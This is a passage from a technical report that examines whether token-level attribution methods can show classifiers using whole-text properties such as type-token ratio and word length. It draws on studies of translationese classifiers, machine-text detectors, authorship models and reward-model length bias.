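For BERT, the best method scored each token by the size of the gradient there. Between 87% and 100% of its top-ranked tokens were planted, depending on the dataset. The range was 59% to 100% for LIME with its best settings, and 47% to 99% for Integrated Gradients. Gradient-size scores are never negative, so they could not show that repetition lowers the output of a type-token ratio classifier.

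Bastings and colleagues deliberately used only cues made of words. They argue that such cues are a natural choice because attribution methods score individual tokens, and that a person would struggle to recognise even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlights. Their procedure extends to other cues "as long as it makes sense to visualize the shortcut with a highlight". Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, also inserted a shortcut into film reviews. One of their attribution methods picked up a cue that was already in the text, giving "10" the highest score, 0.869, in a review that ended "Rating: 4/10".

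Zhou, Booth and colleagues tested a cue spread over the whole text. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A network with an attention layer reached over 97% accuracy, which it could only do by using the articles. Yet the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received 8.6% of the attention. Networks that first select some words and then classify the text from those words alone did much better, and most selected articles almost perfectly. This cue still consisted of particular words, since the method requires changing only part of each text so that it is known which words should score highly.

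In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) set the weights of small networks by hand. One network decides whether a string contains more a's than b's, which is closer to a whole-text property because it depends on every symbol. Leave-one-out with blanks, IG and a simpler gradient method all gave a's positive scores and b's negative scores, as expected. But this property is a difference between two counts, so each symbol contributes a fixed amount before the network's final rescaling. On a task that depended on pairs of symbols, the methods made mistakes. For the string "aacb", where the two a's and the b determine the answer, some heat maps highlighted the c or missed an a.

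Style is another candidate. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite texts in a formal or casual style and linked the style to the label. BERT classified emotions with 89% accuracy when the link held and 30% when they reversed it, so it had learned to use style. We can't tell from the drop in accuracy whether token scores would have revealed this. A formal style also has its own vocabulary, so BERT may have relied on words typical of that style.

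Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, planted no cue. They trained BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, on random sequences of punctuation marks and simple words with random labels. Since nothing in the texts predicted the label, they expected an unbiased method to give its top score to every position and every kind of token equally often. Plain gradients instead gave their top score much more often to certain positions, such as the start of the text. IG's top scores were spread more evenly across positions, but for ModernBERT they tended to fall on full stops rather than commas.

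Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not detect these biases. Both were close to zero for every method, because removing words hardly changes the output of a classifier that has learned nothing. The biases may not come from the attribution methods alone, since a network trained on random labels may itself respond more to the first token. Kamp and colleagues argue that at least some of the methods must add a bias of their own, because six methods applied to the same network disagreed. But methods that measure different things can disagree without any of them being wrong.

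None of these tests uses a planted cue such as TTR. The ratio hardly varies in Kamp and colleagues' data, because a sequence of 20 full stops and commas almost always has two types. Building a test for TTR looks feasible. *Tracr* (2023) introduces a program that converts code in RASP, the language used for the histogram program, into the weights of a transformer, and proposes the resulting models as test cases for explanation methods. A RASP program that computes TTR could give a network whose correct explanation is known in advance. Grading the heat maps would be the difficult part, because the tests above compare scores with a list of correct tokens, and no such list exists for TTR.

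### How people read heat maps

A reader can also misunderstand a heat map whose scores are correct. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed each of 50 crowdworkers 150 review sentences, with the words coloured according to random scores. The workers rated, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. The colours already showed how important each word was, so nothing else should have affected the ratings.

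Word length had a significant effect on the 7,500 ratings, with participants rating short words as less important. Schuff and colleagues suspected that longer words seem more important because they cover a larger coloured area. The effect also appeared with German texts and with real IG scores, but showing the scores as bar charts removed it.

For average word length, the one clue that token scores give is that long words tend to score highest. Readers tend to see long words as important anyway, so their impression is weak evidence unless someone checks the numbers. For type-token ratio, the same bias is likely to make readers underestimate the scores of the most repeated words in English, which are short ones such as "the" and "of".

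### Are the scores unfaithful?

There is a good case that they are not. Leave-one-out shows what would happen to the output if a given word were missing, and for the repetition classifier it is correct six times out of six. An editor who wants to remove the label "repetitive" needs this information, since deleting one "the" is enough. Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness has a definite answer once someone has fixed the claim and the comparisons that test it. That claim need not be about the cause of the decision. On this view, it is the reader who makes the mistake, by treating a fact about one sentence as a rule about all texts.

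The case against calling these scores faithful rests on the definition. The classifier divided the number of types by the number of words, but its scores are the same as those of a classifier that looks for two copies of "the", so they don't show which of the two reasoning processes took place. In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" for a related reason. They argue that an explanation can describe causes correctly and still fail if people will take it to mean something else.

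US credit law similarly requires a lender that rejects an applicant to give reasons that, in the official wording quoted by Shanklin and colleagues, "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must name each factor but need not explain how or why it counted against the applicant. By this standard, an explanation of the repetition classifier would have to include the word "repetition" or something equivalent, so a list of scores for "the" would not be enough.

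Both sides accept the same numbers but disagree about how to interpret a heat map that has no caption. Someone who wants to know which edits would change one label can rely on the narrow claim. Developers looking for shortcuts in a classifier usually want to know what it will do with other texts, and for that purpose the objection is the stronger argument. The narrow claim also becomes less useful as texts get longer, because removing one word then hardly changes the TTR.

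## Evidence from classifiers of translated text

Translated text is a good test case for whole-text properties. Linguists proposed type-token ratio (TTR) and average word length as marks of translation long before neural classifiers existed. Researchers have since trained BERT and similar networks to recognise translations, and several groups have used integrated gradients (IG) or leave-one-out to explain the results.

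### Vocabulary and word length as marks of translation

The term "translationese" comes from the linguist Martin Gellerstam, who in 1986 compared texts written in Swedish with texts translated into Swedish from English. According to *On the Features of Translationese* (Volansky, 2012), Gellerstam saw the differences as a statistical phenomenon, not a sign of poor translation. A translated sentence can be good Swedish even if translations as a group use some words and constructions unusually often.

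Some of these differences are traces of the source language, which linguists call interference. Others may occur whatever the source language is. The best-known candidate is simplification, which would give translations a lower TTR and average word length. Volansky cites a 1996 study that found lower TTRs in translations, and a 2010 study of Spanish in which TTR was the most informative feature.

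Volansky tested 32 proposed features of translationese, including type-token ratio and average word length, on English text from the European Parliament. Half of the text was original and half was translated from ten other languages. Volansky cut it into chunks of about 2,000 tokens so that text length wouldn't affect the results, then trained a support vector machine (SVM) for each feature or family of features. An SVM is a standard classifier, and the linear form used here adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

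| Feature | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | 72% |
| Average word length | 66% |
| Average sentence length | 65% |
| Frequencies of punctuation marks | 80–85% |
| Frequencies of function words, such as "the" and "of" | 96% |
| Sequences of three parts of speech | 98% |

Both properties therefore help to identify translations in long texts, although grammatical features work much better. A classifier's accuracy does not indicate whether translations or originals have the higher value. Classifiers using sentence length, for example, did better than chance because the translations had longer sentences, the opposite of what the simplification hypothesis predicts.

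Most neural classifiers of translated text classify much shorter texts, either paragraphs of about 80 tokens or single sentences. TTR and average word length are noisier in such short texts. Random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of words, so it is about five times as large at 80 tokens as at 2,000. If the difference between the classes stays the same and all other variation is random, accuracy would fall from 72% to about 55% for TTR and from 66% to about 53% for average word length, according to a rough estimate made for this report.

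The same estimate for sequences of three parts of speech predicts a fall from 98% to about 66%. In *Comparing Feature-Engineering and Feature-Learning Approaches for Multilingual Translationese Classification*, Pylypenko and colleagues obtained 69.7% with such sequences on English paragraphs, so the estimate seems about right. TTR and average word length can therefore help a network trained on paragraphs much less than one trained on long texts.

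### Swapping features and classifiers

Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues ran the most detailed experiments on what neural classifiers of translations learn. They used about 42,000 German paragraphs from the European Parliament, half of them originals and half translations from Spanish. An SVM with 108 hand-crafted features classified 73.2% of the test paragraphs correctly, while a fine-tuned BERT reached 92.2%.

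Type-token ratio and average word length are among the 108 features. The others include paragraph length, 18 ratios for parts of speech and 25 measures of how common the paragraph's words and phrases are. The largest group is 60 measures of how well simple language models predict the paragraph's words or parts of speech.

BERT's advantage of 19 points could come from better features or from a better way of combining them. To find out which, Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues gave each classifier the other's features:

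| Input | Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 108 hand-crafted features | SVM | 73.2% |
| 108 hand-crafted features | BERT's final layer alone | 72.0% |
| 108 hand-crafted features, converted into 80 embeddings | BERT, trained from scratch | 72.8% |
| Text | BERT, trained from scratch | 89.3% |
| Text | BERT, pretrained and fine-tuned | 92.2% |
| Internal numbers of the fine-tuned BERT | SVM | 92.0% |

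Accuracy depends almost entirely on the features. An SVM with BERT's features does as well as BERT, and BERT does no better than an SVM when it has only the hand-crafted features. A gradient boosting classifier, which can combine features in more complicated ways than a linear SVM, also reached only 72.3% with the hand-crafted features.

TTR and average word length can therefore explain at most part of BERT's accuracy. Even combined with 106 other features, they give about 73%, so BERT must get the remaining 19 points from information that the feature list does not contain. The swaps don't show whether BERT uses either property for part of its accuracy, because Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues always exchanged the features as a complete set and never changed a paragraph's TTR alone.

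They also froze a BERT that they had trained to predict all 108 features from the text, then trained an SVM on its internal representations to recognise translations. The SVM reached 74.9% accuracy, about the same as with the features themselves. With BERT's own final layer in place of the SVM, accuracy was only 59.6%. They concluded that the frozen network encodes the features well enough but that the final layer uses them less effectively.

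That conclusion applies to the features as a group. The mean squared error of the predictions was 0.0041 over all 108 features, or a typical error of about 0.06. If the features were scaled as in the 2021 study, with a maximum of 1 for each, this error is small for a feature that varies widely between paragraphs but large for one that hardly varies. The average error therefore doesn't show how well the network predicted TTR.

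### What integrated gradients highlighted

The tokens with the highest average IG scores included Spanish and Latin American place names, as well as nouns such as "virus", "soja" (soya) and "clinton", which probably reflect subjects that happened to come up in only one of the two classes.

Two punctuation marks also ranked high. The bullet point counted towards "original", which may be an accident of how the documents were formatted. The semicolon counted towards "translation", which might be another accident, or might be real translationese if Spanish joins clauses with semicolons more often than German and the translators kept them.

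Simple past verbs such as "sagte" (said) and "erklärte" (explained) also counted towards "translation". German speakers usually use the perfect tense, "hat gesagt", when speaking. Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues suggest that translators of the speeches chose the form more common in writing.

These discoveries are useful and show IG at its best, because each concerns a token with its own meaning or grammatical form. But the lists would probably look much the same if BERT also used TTR. The words that repeat most often are articles and prepositions, whose scores are averaged over thousands of paragraphs, while a rare word can reach the top of the list with just a few high scores.

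### Are the hand-crafted features a subset of what BERT learns?

Based on two kinds of evidence, Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues think the hand-crafted features are likely "a (possibly partial) subset" of the features BERT learns. If BERT learned every hand-crafted feature, it would have learned TTR and average word length.

The first result comes from a BERT that had learned to predict the 108 hand-crafted features. Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues unfroze it and trained it to recognise translations. It reached 89.3% accuracy, the same as a BERT trained from scratch, so learning the features in advance brought no benefit. BERT may learn the features anyway, or it may discard them during the second round of training, which Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues also mention. It may also not need them, because other cues in the text may carry all the information about the label that the features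 could provide.

The second kind of evidence is a comparison of IG heat maps. The maps of the unfrozen network looked similar to those of the BERT trained from scratch. The maps of the frozen network, which could use only what it had learned about the hand-crafted features, looked very different, though some tokens had similar scores. During training, some scores changed sign in the network trained from scratch, while the pattern in the unfrozen network settled early. The researchers took this as a sign that the hand-crafted features were a useful starting point and so part of what BERT ends up learning.

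The heat maps cannot support this conclusion for TTR. Networks A, B and C all compute the ratio but had different IG maps for "a a b", so a difference between maps does not prove that one network fails to compute it. Similar maps do not prove that two networks both compute it, either. The comparison was also informal, since it relied on looking at the maps of one translated and one original paragraph.

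The similarity may also have a simpler explanation, which is that the two networks learned the same cues regardless of what they started with, because they had the same architecture, training paragraphs and final accuracy. Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues come close to this view when they write that fine-tuning "dissolves" what the network had learned about the hand-crafted features. If so, the maps are evidence that this earlier learning did not matter, but they do not show whether TTR is one of the cues.

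### Comparing outputs with one feature at a time

Pylypenko and colleagues had already looked at the features individually. They used paragraphs in German, English and Spanish and trained three kinds of network on them. BERT reached 89.6% accuracy, a simplified transformer 84.5% and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes words in order, 84.4%. For each of the 108 features, they then fitted a straight line

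y = w · x + b

to about 19,000 test paragraphs, where x is the value of the feature and y is the probability of "translation" that the network gave the paragraph. The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in y that the line accounts for. They also fitted lines to the true labels.

| | Average word length | Type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Significant for BERT's output | yes | no |
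| Significant for the LSTM's output | yes | no |
| Significant for the simplified transformer's output | yes | no |
| Significant for the true labels | yes | no |
| Rank by weight in an SVM with all 108 features | 11 | 16 |

The paper's chart shows R² only for the ten best features of each network, most of which concern parts of speech, on a scale of thousandths. The significance tests put a limit on R² for the other features. Each regression uses one feature and the same paragraphs, so a feature is significant exactly when its R² is above a fixed threshold. At the 99.9% confidence level, a standard test with 19,000 paragraphs puts that threshold at about 0.0006. TTR was not significant for any of the three networks, so it accounts for less than 0.06% of the variation in each one's output. For BERT, 56 features were significant, including average word length, so average word length ranks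 somewhere in the first 56 and TTR ranks 57th at best.

The most direct evidence on type-token ratio in these studies is negative. BERT's output hardly varied with the raw ratio. The ratio did not separate the true classes either, so learning it as a cue by itself would not have helped a network classify the texts.

It is less clear why TTR failed here after reaching 72% accuracy in Volansky's experiment. The shorter texts are only part of the reason, because even an accuracy of 55%, the rough estimate for 80 tokens, would correspond to an R² of about 0.013 for the true labels, more than 20 times the threshold. Volansky's chunks were all in English and nearly equal in length, while these paragraphs vary in length, which strongly affects TTR, and come from three languages whose typical ratios may well differ. Both add variation unrelated to translation, which can hide a small difference between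 the classes.

A neural network could adjust for language and paragraph length, since it can recognise both. It might respond to vocabulary that is repetitive for an 80-word German paragraph, and its output could still be almost unrelated to the raw type-token ratio (TTR). The SVM's weights are weak evidence that TTR helps in combination with other features. TTR had the 16th-largest weight although it was useless alone, perhaps because it helped to correct for paragraph length, which had the largest weight. The evidence is weak because the SVM was right only 58.9% of the time.

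The positive result for average word length is weak evidence as well. Word length is related to the true labels, so the output of any accurate classifier will be related to it, whether or not the classifier uses it. Almost exactly the same features were significant for BERT as for the labels. Pylypenko and colleagues say their R² values are too low to conclude that the hand-crafted features explain what the networks learned.

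### How much of the accuracy comes from names?

The place names in the IG lists suggest that BERT may recognise translations from Spanish by mentions of Spain. If it relied mainly on such clues, whole-text properties could explain little of its accuracy. Borah, Pylypenko and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Spurious Correlation in Classification*, tested this on the same German paragraphs. They replaced each name of a person, place or organisation with a tag for its type and trained BERT again. Accuracy fell from 92% to 89%. It was 90% when they trained BERT on the original paragraphs and replaced the names only in the test.

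Chen and Toral (2025), in *From Shortcuts to Balance*, obtained a similar result for machine translation. They used Google Translate to translate German news sentences into English and Chinese, then trained classifiers to distinguish the translations from news originally written in those languages. Hiding the names in the training sentences lowered accuracy from 86.4% to 84.3% for English and from 92.6% to 92.0% for Chinese.

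Most of the accuracy therefore seems to come from something other than names, but both experiments probably underestimate the role of names. The program Borah and colleagues used to find names detected only 42% of those in a hand-labelled sample. After the replacement, "alpen" (the Alps) was still among the top IG tokens for originals. Chen and Toral compared the average IG scores of names and other words. With the method of combining scores that showed the largest change, names in English scored about 3.5 times as high as other words before the masking and about 2.2 times as high afterwards.

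Topics involve more than names, so Borah and colleagues also used topic models, which sort texts into groups by content without access to the labels. They then gave every paragraph the majority label of its group. This was right for up to 62% of the paragraphs, and they recommend 62% instead of 50% as the baseline for this dataset. A little of the difference is due to chance, because the majority label is right for at least half of any group. With 207 equal groups, as many as their best model produced, chance alone would give about 53%. With or without a correction for chance, these topics predict the label much less accurately than BERT, which reaches 92%.

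Another of their experiments bears more directly on whole-text properties. They replaced every word with its part of speech, turning each sentence into a sequence such as adverb, verb, adverb, article, noun. A smaller BERT trained on these sequences reached 78% accuracy. The sequences did not show how words were spelled or which words were repeated, so the model could not compute TTR and could estimate average word length only indirectly, for example from the proportion of nouns and articles. Grammar alone can therefore provide two-thirds of the full classifier's advantage over guessing.

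Accuracy is 11 points higher with the words restored and the names hidden than with parts of speech alone. TTR and average word length could contribute to this difference, but so could the simple past verbs, the remaining topic words and any phrases that translators favour. The experiments did not separate their effects.

Replacing names also changes the whole-text properties. If a paragraph has 80 words and 60 types and mentions five places once each, replacing all five names with one tag lowers the number of types to 56 and the TTR from 0.75 to 0.70. Paragraphs with more names change more. Average word length changes too, depending on how the network represents the tags. If a classifier did use either property, part of the small drop in accuracy could come from these changes and not from the loss of the names.

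### Retraining on the highest-scored words

If a classifier relied only on a few high-scoring words, a new classifier trained on just those words should be nearly as accurate. Sizov, España-Bonet and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Analysing Translation Artifacts*, using original sentences from the European Parliament and translations from nine sources: human translators, four conventional translation systems such as DeepL and Google Translate, and four large language models. For each source, they trained a classifier based on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual network similar to BERT, and scored the words of every training sentence with leave-one-out and IG.

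They then reduced each training sentence to its one, three or five highest-scored words, trained new classifiers on these fragments and tested them on complete sentences. The average accuracies over the nine sources were:

| Training text | Leave-one-out | IG |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scored word | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Three highest-scored words | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Five highest-scored words | 0.72 | 0.66 |

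With full training sentences, accuracy ranged from 0.79 for human translations to 0.92 for Google Translate and averaged 0.87. Guessing gives 0.5. The top five words therefore preserve about 60% of the advantage over guessing if leave-one-out selects them, and about 45% if IG does.

Sizov and colleagues conclude that both methods "work as intended" because the accuracy stays high. They add that leave-one-out is better at finding the single most important word and IG at capturing a wider range of important words. The averages support only the claim about leave-one-out, which did better than IG with one, three and five words. IG had the best individual result, 0.83 for Google Translate with five words, but for the same system its accuracy was 0.50, no better than guessing, with one word and with three. Such a large jump from adding two words suggests that accuracy depends on more than the quality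 of the attribution scores.

It is also hard to judge whether 0.72 is high, because there is no comparison with five words chosen at random. If random words gave 0.65, the scores would have added little.

There are more ordinary explanations for the missing accuracy than the scores' inability to represent whole-text properties. The fragments lack most of the grammar, which was enough for 78% accuracy in the experiment with parts of speech, and every informative word after the fifth. The new classifiers also learned from fragments of at most five words but then had to classify complete sentences, which could lower their accuracy even if the five words were the right ones.

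TTR probably doesn't explain this gap. Few words repeat within a single sentence, so the ratio is usually close to 1 for both originals and translations. Average word length is a more plausible explanation because it varies between sentences, but five selected words give a poor estimate of it. If the selection favours long words in both classes, a classifier trained on the fragments would learn average word lengths that are too high for complete sentences.

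Sizov and colleagues acknowledge that their results rest entirely on lexical features, the individual words that leave-one-out and IG pick out. They note that translation also leaves traces in syntax and meaning, which they did not study. Their results also don't cover TTR or average word length.

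## Evidence from detectors of machine-written text and authorship models

Detectors of machine-written text, much like translation classifiers, have to separate two kinds of fluent text on the same subjects, and few single words are enough to tell them apart. Vocabulary variety can help. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), lexical diversity was the most important hand-crafted feature in each of four text-length groups. However, many of the most accurate detectors take the text itself as input, and Pudasaini and colleagues note that few studies use explanations to find out which signals detectors rely on.

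*An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, 2024) surveys eight papers that explain such detectors. In five of them, the researchers looked for patterns in individual explanations. They found stock phrases, rare words in unsuitable contexts, and restaurant reviews that described the restaurant in general terms, where a person would describe a visit. Mitrović and colleagues also reported a general lack of lexical diversity. They may well be right about the texts, but token scores alone could not have shown that the detector used this feature. A reader can notice a narrow vocabulary by reading enough ChatGPT reviews, without an explanation method.

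### Three detectors and three explanation methods

Schoenegger and colleagues tested the explanations themselves. They used 305 texts of 50 to 150 words on finance, medicine and computer science, half by people and half by ChatGPT. They chose three detectors:

- The ChatGPT detector is a version of RoBERTa, a network similar to BERT, that Guo and colleagues had trained on ChatGPT's answers. It classified 99% of the texts correctly.
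- The GPT-2 detector is the same kind of network, but Solaiman and colleagues had trained it on the output of GPT-2, an older language model. Its accuracy was 92%.
- DetectGPT needs no training. It compares the probability that a language model gives a text with the probabilities of slightly rewritten versions, because machine-written text tends to lose more probability when something rewrites it. In a simplified version with 5 rewrites instead of 100, its accuracy was 74%.

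They explained each decision with SHAP, LIME and Anchors. To keep the running times similar, they gave LIME at most 1,000 altered copies of each text instead of the usual 5,000, so their results may understate what LIME can do. SHAP and LIME "removed" a token by replacing it with a mask symbol. If a detector used type-token ratio (TTR), the SHAP and LIME scores would therefore depend on how the detector counted the masks.

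### The pointing game

The pointing game tests explanations against a known answer. Schoenegger and colleagues joined random sentences from human and ChatGPT texts into new documents and ran the detectors on them. If a detector labelled a document "machine", the explanation scored a hit when the token with the highest score for that label came from a ChatGPT sentence. Anchors returns an unranked set of words, so its score was the share of those words that came from sentences whose source matched the label.

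| Explanation | ChatGPT detector | GPT-2 detector | DetectGPT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.812 | 0.631 | 0.635 | 0.692 |
| Anchors | 0.681 | 0.492 | 0.596 | 0.589 |
| Random scores | 0.635 | 0.484 | 0.577 | 0.565 |
| LIME | 0.605 | 0.402 | 0.631 | 0.546 |

SHAP did significantly better than Anchors, and Anchors did significantly better than random scores. LIME did not differ significantly from random scores (p = 0.143).

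A random token scores a hit whenever it comes from the class that the detector chose. For the GPT-2 detector, this happened 48% of the time, which suggests that its label had little to do with which kind of text made up more of the document. This makes the game's assumption that a "machine" label comes from the machine-written sentences look doubtful for this detector.

The assumption fails altogether for whole-text properties. Suppose a detector labels a text "machine" if its TTR is low, and a ChatGPT answer has five 20-word sentences that each use its topic word once. A document made of five such sentences from ChatGPT answers on five different topics would contain five topic words once each instead of one topic word five times, so it would have four more types and its TTR would be 0.04 higher. The largest difference that Pudasaini and colleagues found between the mean TTRs of human and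 AI texts was 0.035, so splicing alone could turn a "machine" label into a "human" one, although every sentence came from ChatGPT.

A repeated word can also appear once in a human sentence and once in a machine sentence, and then a hit would be due to chance.

Token-level attribution does only slightly better with average word length. If the human sentences average 4.5 letters per word and the machine sentences 5, an equal mixture averages 4.75. The longest words would get the highest scores for "machine", and they would come from machine sentences somewhat more often than not. An explanation that described such a detector exactly could therefore score barely above chance.

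So a low score in this game does not show that an explanation is wrong, but a high score is more useful. SHAP scored 0.812 for the ChatGPT detector, well above the 0.635 for random scores. This is good evidence that the detector responds to cues within particular sentences, at least in spliced documents. It may still also use vocabulary variety or word length in ordinary documents.

### Token removal and stability

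In another test, Schoenegger and colleagues masked the highest-scored tokens one after another and tracked the detectors' accuracy. The detectors had made 810 correct decisions at the start. With ten tokens masked, accuracy on these fell by the following amounts:

| Ranking of the tokens | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random | 51.2 |
| SHAP | 50.4 |
| LIME | 46.9 |
| Anchors | 28.3 |

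Removing ten random tokens affected the detector's decisions as much as removing the ten that SHAP ranked highest. The token-removal figures therefore do not support Schoenegger's statement that SHAP beat the random baseline in both faithfulness tests. The low figure for Anchors is less surprising, because Anchors searches for words that are enough to keep a decision, and removing those words need not change it.

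A detector that uses a whole-text property such as type-token ratio (TTR) could produce this pattern. If 60 words of a 100-word text occur only once, masking ten words at random removes about six types and adds one, the mask itself, which lowers the TTR by about 0.05. But a detector that never learned to handle masks could produce the same pattern without using TTR. Schoenegger and colleagues compared several ways of removing tokens and found none that worked equally well for all three detectors.

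The results for the 105 initially wrong decisions are harder to interpret. Random masking corrected 75.1% of them, compared with 62.3% for SHAP and 57.3% for LIME, while Anchors corrected all of them. DetectGPT's accuracy was 74%, so it must have made about 79 of the 105 errors, and these figures therefore mostly describe that one detector.

SHAP led more clearly in the stability tests. Schoenegger and colleagues explained each text five times and measured agreement between the explanations on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. SHAP scored 0.695, Anchors 0.160 and LIME 0.136. SHAP is deterministic for the two trained detectors, and its average is below 1 mainly because DetectGPT's own outputs vary. After small edits that left the label unchanged, agreement was 0.596 for SHAP, 0.394 for LIME and 0.210 for Anchors.

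They also cut off the end of each text and had a language model write new endings until the label changed. The new ending should have a higher average score for the new label than the unchanged beginning. This was true of 77% of SHAP's explanations, 59% of LIME's and 29% of Anchors', compared with 50% for random scores.

This last test suits whole-text properties better than the pointing game does, because the new ending caused the change whatever features the detector was using. Token scores could still fail it for a good reason. If the new ending repeats words from the beginning and so lowers the type-token ratio, leave-one-out gives both copies of a word the same score, and half the credit goes to the unchanged beginning.

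### Can people predict a detector from its explanations?

Schoenegger and colleagues recruited 36 students and researchers with a background in computer science, 27 of whom had never used explanation methods. Each participant worked with one detector and one explanation method, so 12 people saw each method. The study had four phases:

1. Participants looked at 18 texts with the detector's decisions.
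2. They guessed the detector's decisions on 18 other texts.
3. They saw the first 18 texts again, now with explanations.
4. They guessed the decisions on the second 18 texts again.

In phase 3, they also rated from 1 to 5 whether each explanation helped them understand the decision, understand how the detector works and predict its behaviour.

| Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | p | Average ratings |
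|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.741 | 0.644 | 0.006 | 3.60, 3.37, 3.31 |
| SHAP | 0.755 | 0.778 | 0.551 | 3.06, 2.86, 2.84 |
| Anchors | 0.694 | 0.699 | 1.000 | 2.57, 2.48, 2.51 |

The participants who saw LIME's explanations rated them as the most useful, but their accuracy fell after seeing them. The 12 participants each gave answers on 18 texts, for a total of 216 answers per round. About 160 were right before the explanations and 139 after. Accuracy fell for all three detectors. The p-value probably overstates the certainty because answers from the same person are not independent, but there is no sign that LIME helped. SHAP's gain was about five more correct answers out of 216.

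The design was favourable to token scores. The researchers paired each text in the first set with one in the second that had a similar explanation, so that a cue from one would be useful in the other. A participant who learned that a certain word counted towards "machine" had a fair chance of meeting that word again.

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that token scores help less here than in sentiment analysis because the range of possible features is much larger. A film review contains obvious words of praise or blame, while a detector may respond to "subtle frequency choices or constructions". They also suggest that the length of the explanations had an effect, since LIME showed only the ten most influential words and SHAP scored every word. Schoenegger adds that the ratings may also reflect LIME's use of a bar chart, a format most people already know.

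The length of the explanations could account for the difference between LIME and SHAP, but it cannot explain why SHAP, which scores every word, brought no significant improvement either. The larger range of features could explain that, and vocabulary variety would be one such feature. But the study did not measure whether any of the three detectors used TTR or average word length, and participants would have had just as much trouble with a detector that relied on hundreds of individual words, each with a small effect.

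### Authorship models

Authorship models estimate whether the same person wrote two texts. Most current ones convert each text into a list of numbers and compare the lists. Alshomary, Ri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution* that LIME and SHAP scores may be easy to interpret in sentiment analysis, but that authorship predictions "might rely on features beyond the level of tokens", such as syntax or the organisation of a text.

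Alshomary and colleagues offer this as a reason for developing their own method, which describes a text's style in words. They do not test LIME or SHAP on an authorship model, so "might" is appropriate. Their examples do not include TTR or word length, though their reasoning applies to both. *IXAM* (2025) also explains authorship models through features of style at several levels of detail.

*AuthBench* (2026) tests how well models find other texts by the same author. For a Llama model with eight billion parameters, the score for finding one among the top five results rose from 0.135 for short documents to 0.543 for extra-long ones. This fits the idea that authorship models use properties of whole texts, since averages and ratios become more reliable as texts get longer. But longer texts also contain more of an author's favourite words, which would raise the score too.

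Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, come closer to a direct test. They studied models that share the same pretrained network and training data but compare texts in different ways. One averages the internal numbers of all tokens in a text and compares the averages. Another, called late interaction, looks for the most similar token in the other text for each token and adds up the similarities:

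score = Σ max similarity(hᵢ, kⱼ), with the maximum over all tokens j of the other text and the sum over all tokens i of the first.

Here hᵢ and kⱼ are the tokens' hidden states after the last layer. In a search among scholarly papers, late interaction had a recall of 0.485 in the top 20 results, about four times the 0.121 for averaging.

At the best layer, probes accounted for about 58% of the variance in average word length in every model, including one that had not been trained to recognise authors. Type-token ratio was also among the properties that probes recovered best, with nearly identical results across the models. How easily a probe can recover these properties is therefore little evidence of how well a model recognises authors, and none of whether the model uses the properties.

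To find which layers determine the models' authorship judgements, Kulumba and colleagues replaced the activations from a text by the wrong author with those from a text by the right one, one layer at a time. The information needed for the judgement was present by layer 10 of 23 in the averaging model and by layer 16 in the late-interaction model. Each replacement changed everything encoded at a layer, including type-token ratio and word length, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of either feature.

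The difference in performance still suggests that properties such as average word length don't carry most of the information about authorship. If each token's internal numbers record its length, averaging them preserves the text's average word length. A model built on averages should therefore do well if such properties mattered most, but this one did badly. The evidence is weak because averaging also makes training harder. As Kulumba and colleagues show, it gives every token the same training signal, so training can't focus on the tokens that distinguish authors.

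Late interaction also illustrates a problem with token scores. Its output is a sum with one term for each token of the first text, so the terms break down the score completely and accurately. But each hᵢ has passed through many layers of attention and can contain information from the entire text. If the network had computed the TTR and stored it at every token, the breakdown would spread the TTR's effect over all the tokens, and the terms would still add up to the score.

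### Reward models and the length of answers

Reward models show a well-documented whole-text effect. A reward model takes a question and an answer and scores the answer's quality with a single number. Developers use these scores to train language models to give answers that people prefer. People choose the longer of two answers more often than the shorter one, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that reward models learn from these choices to treat length as a sign of quality.

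Recent measurements show that the preference can go either way. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem they had a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a wordy correct answer, with average lengths of 184, 171 and 477 words. They measured how often each model gave the correct answer a higher reward than the wrong one:

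| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Wordy correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, did no better than guessing when the answers had similar lengths, but it usually chose the correct answer when the correct one was much longer. The four newer models did worse with these longer answers. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can create the opposite bias.

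Length may not be the only cause, because the wordy answers also have less information per word and, since type-token ratio falls as texts get longer, almost certainly have more repetitive vocabulary. A reward model that penalised repetition could produce the same results as one that penalised length.

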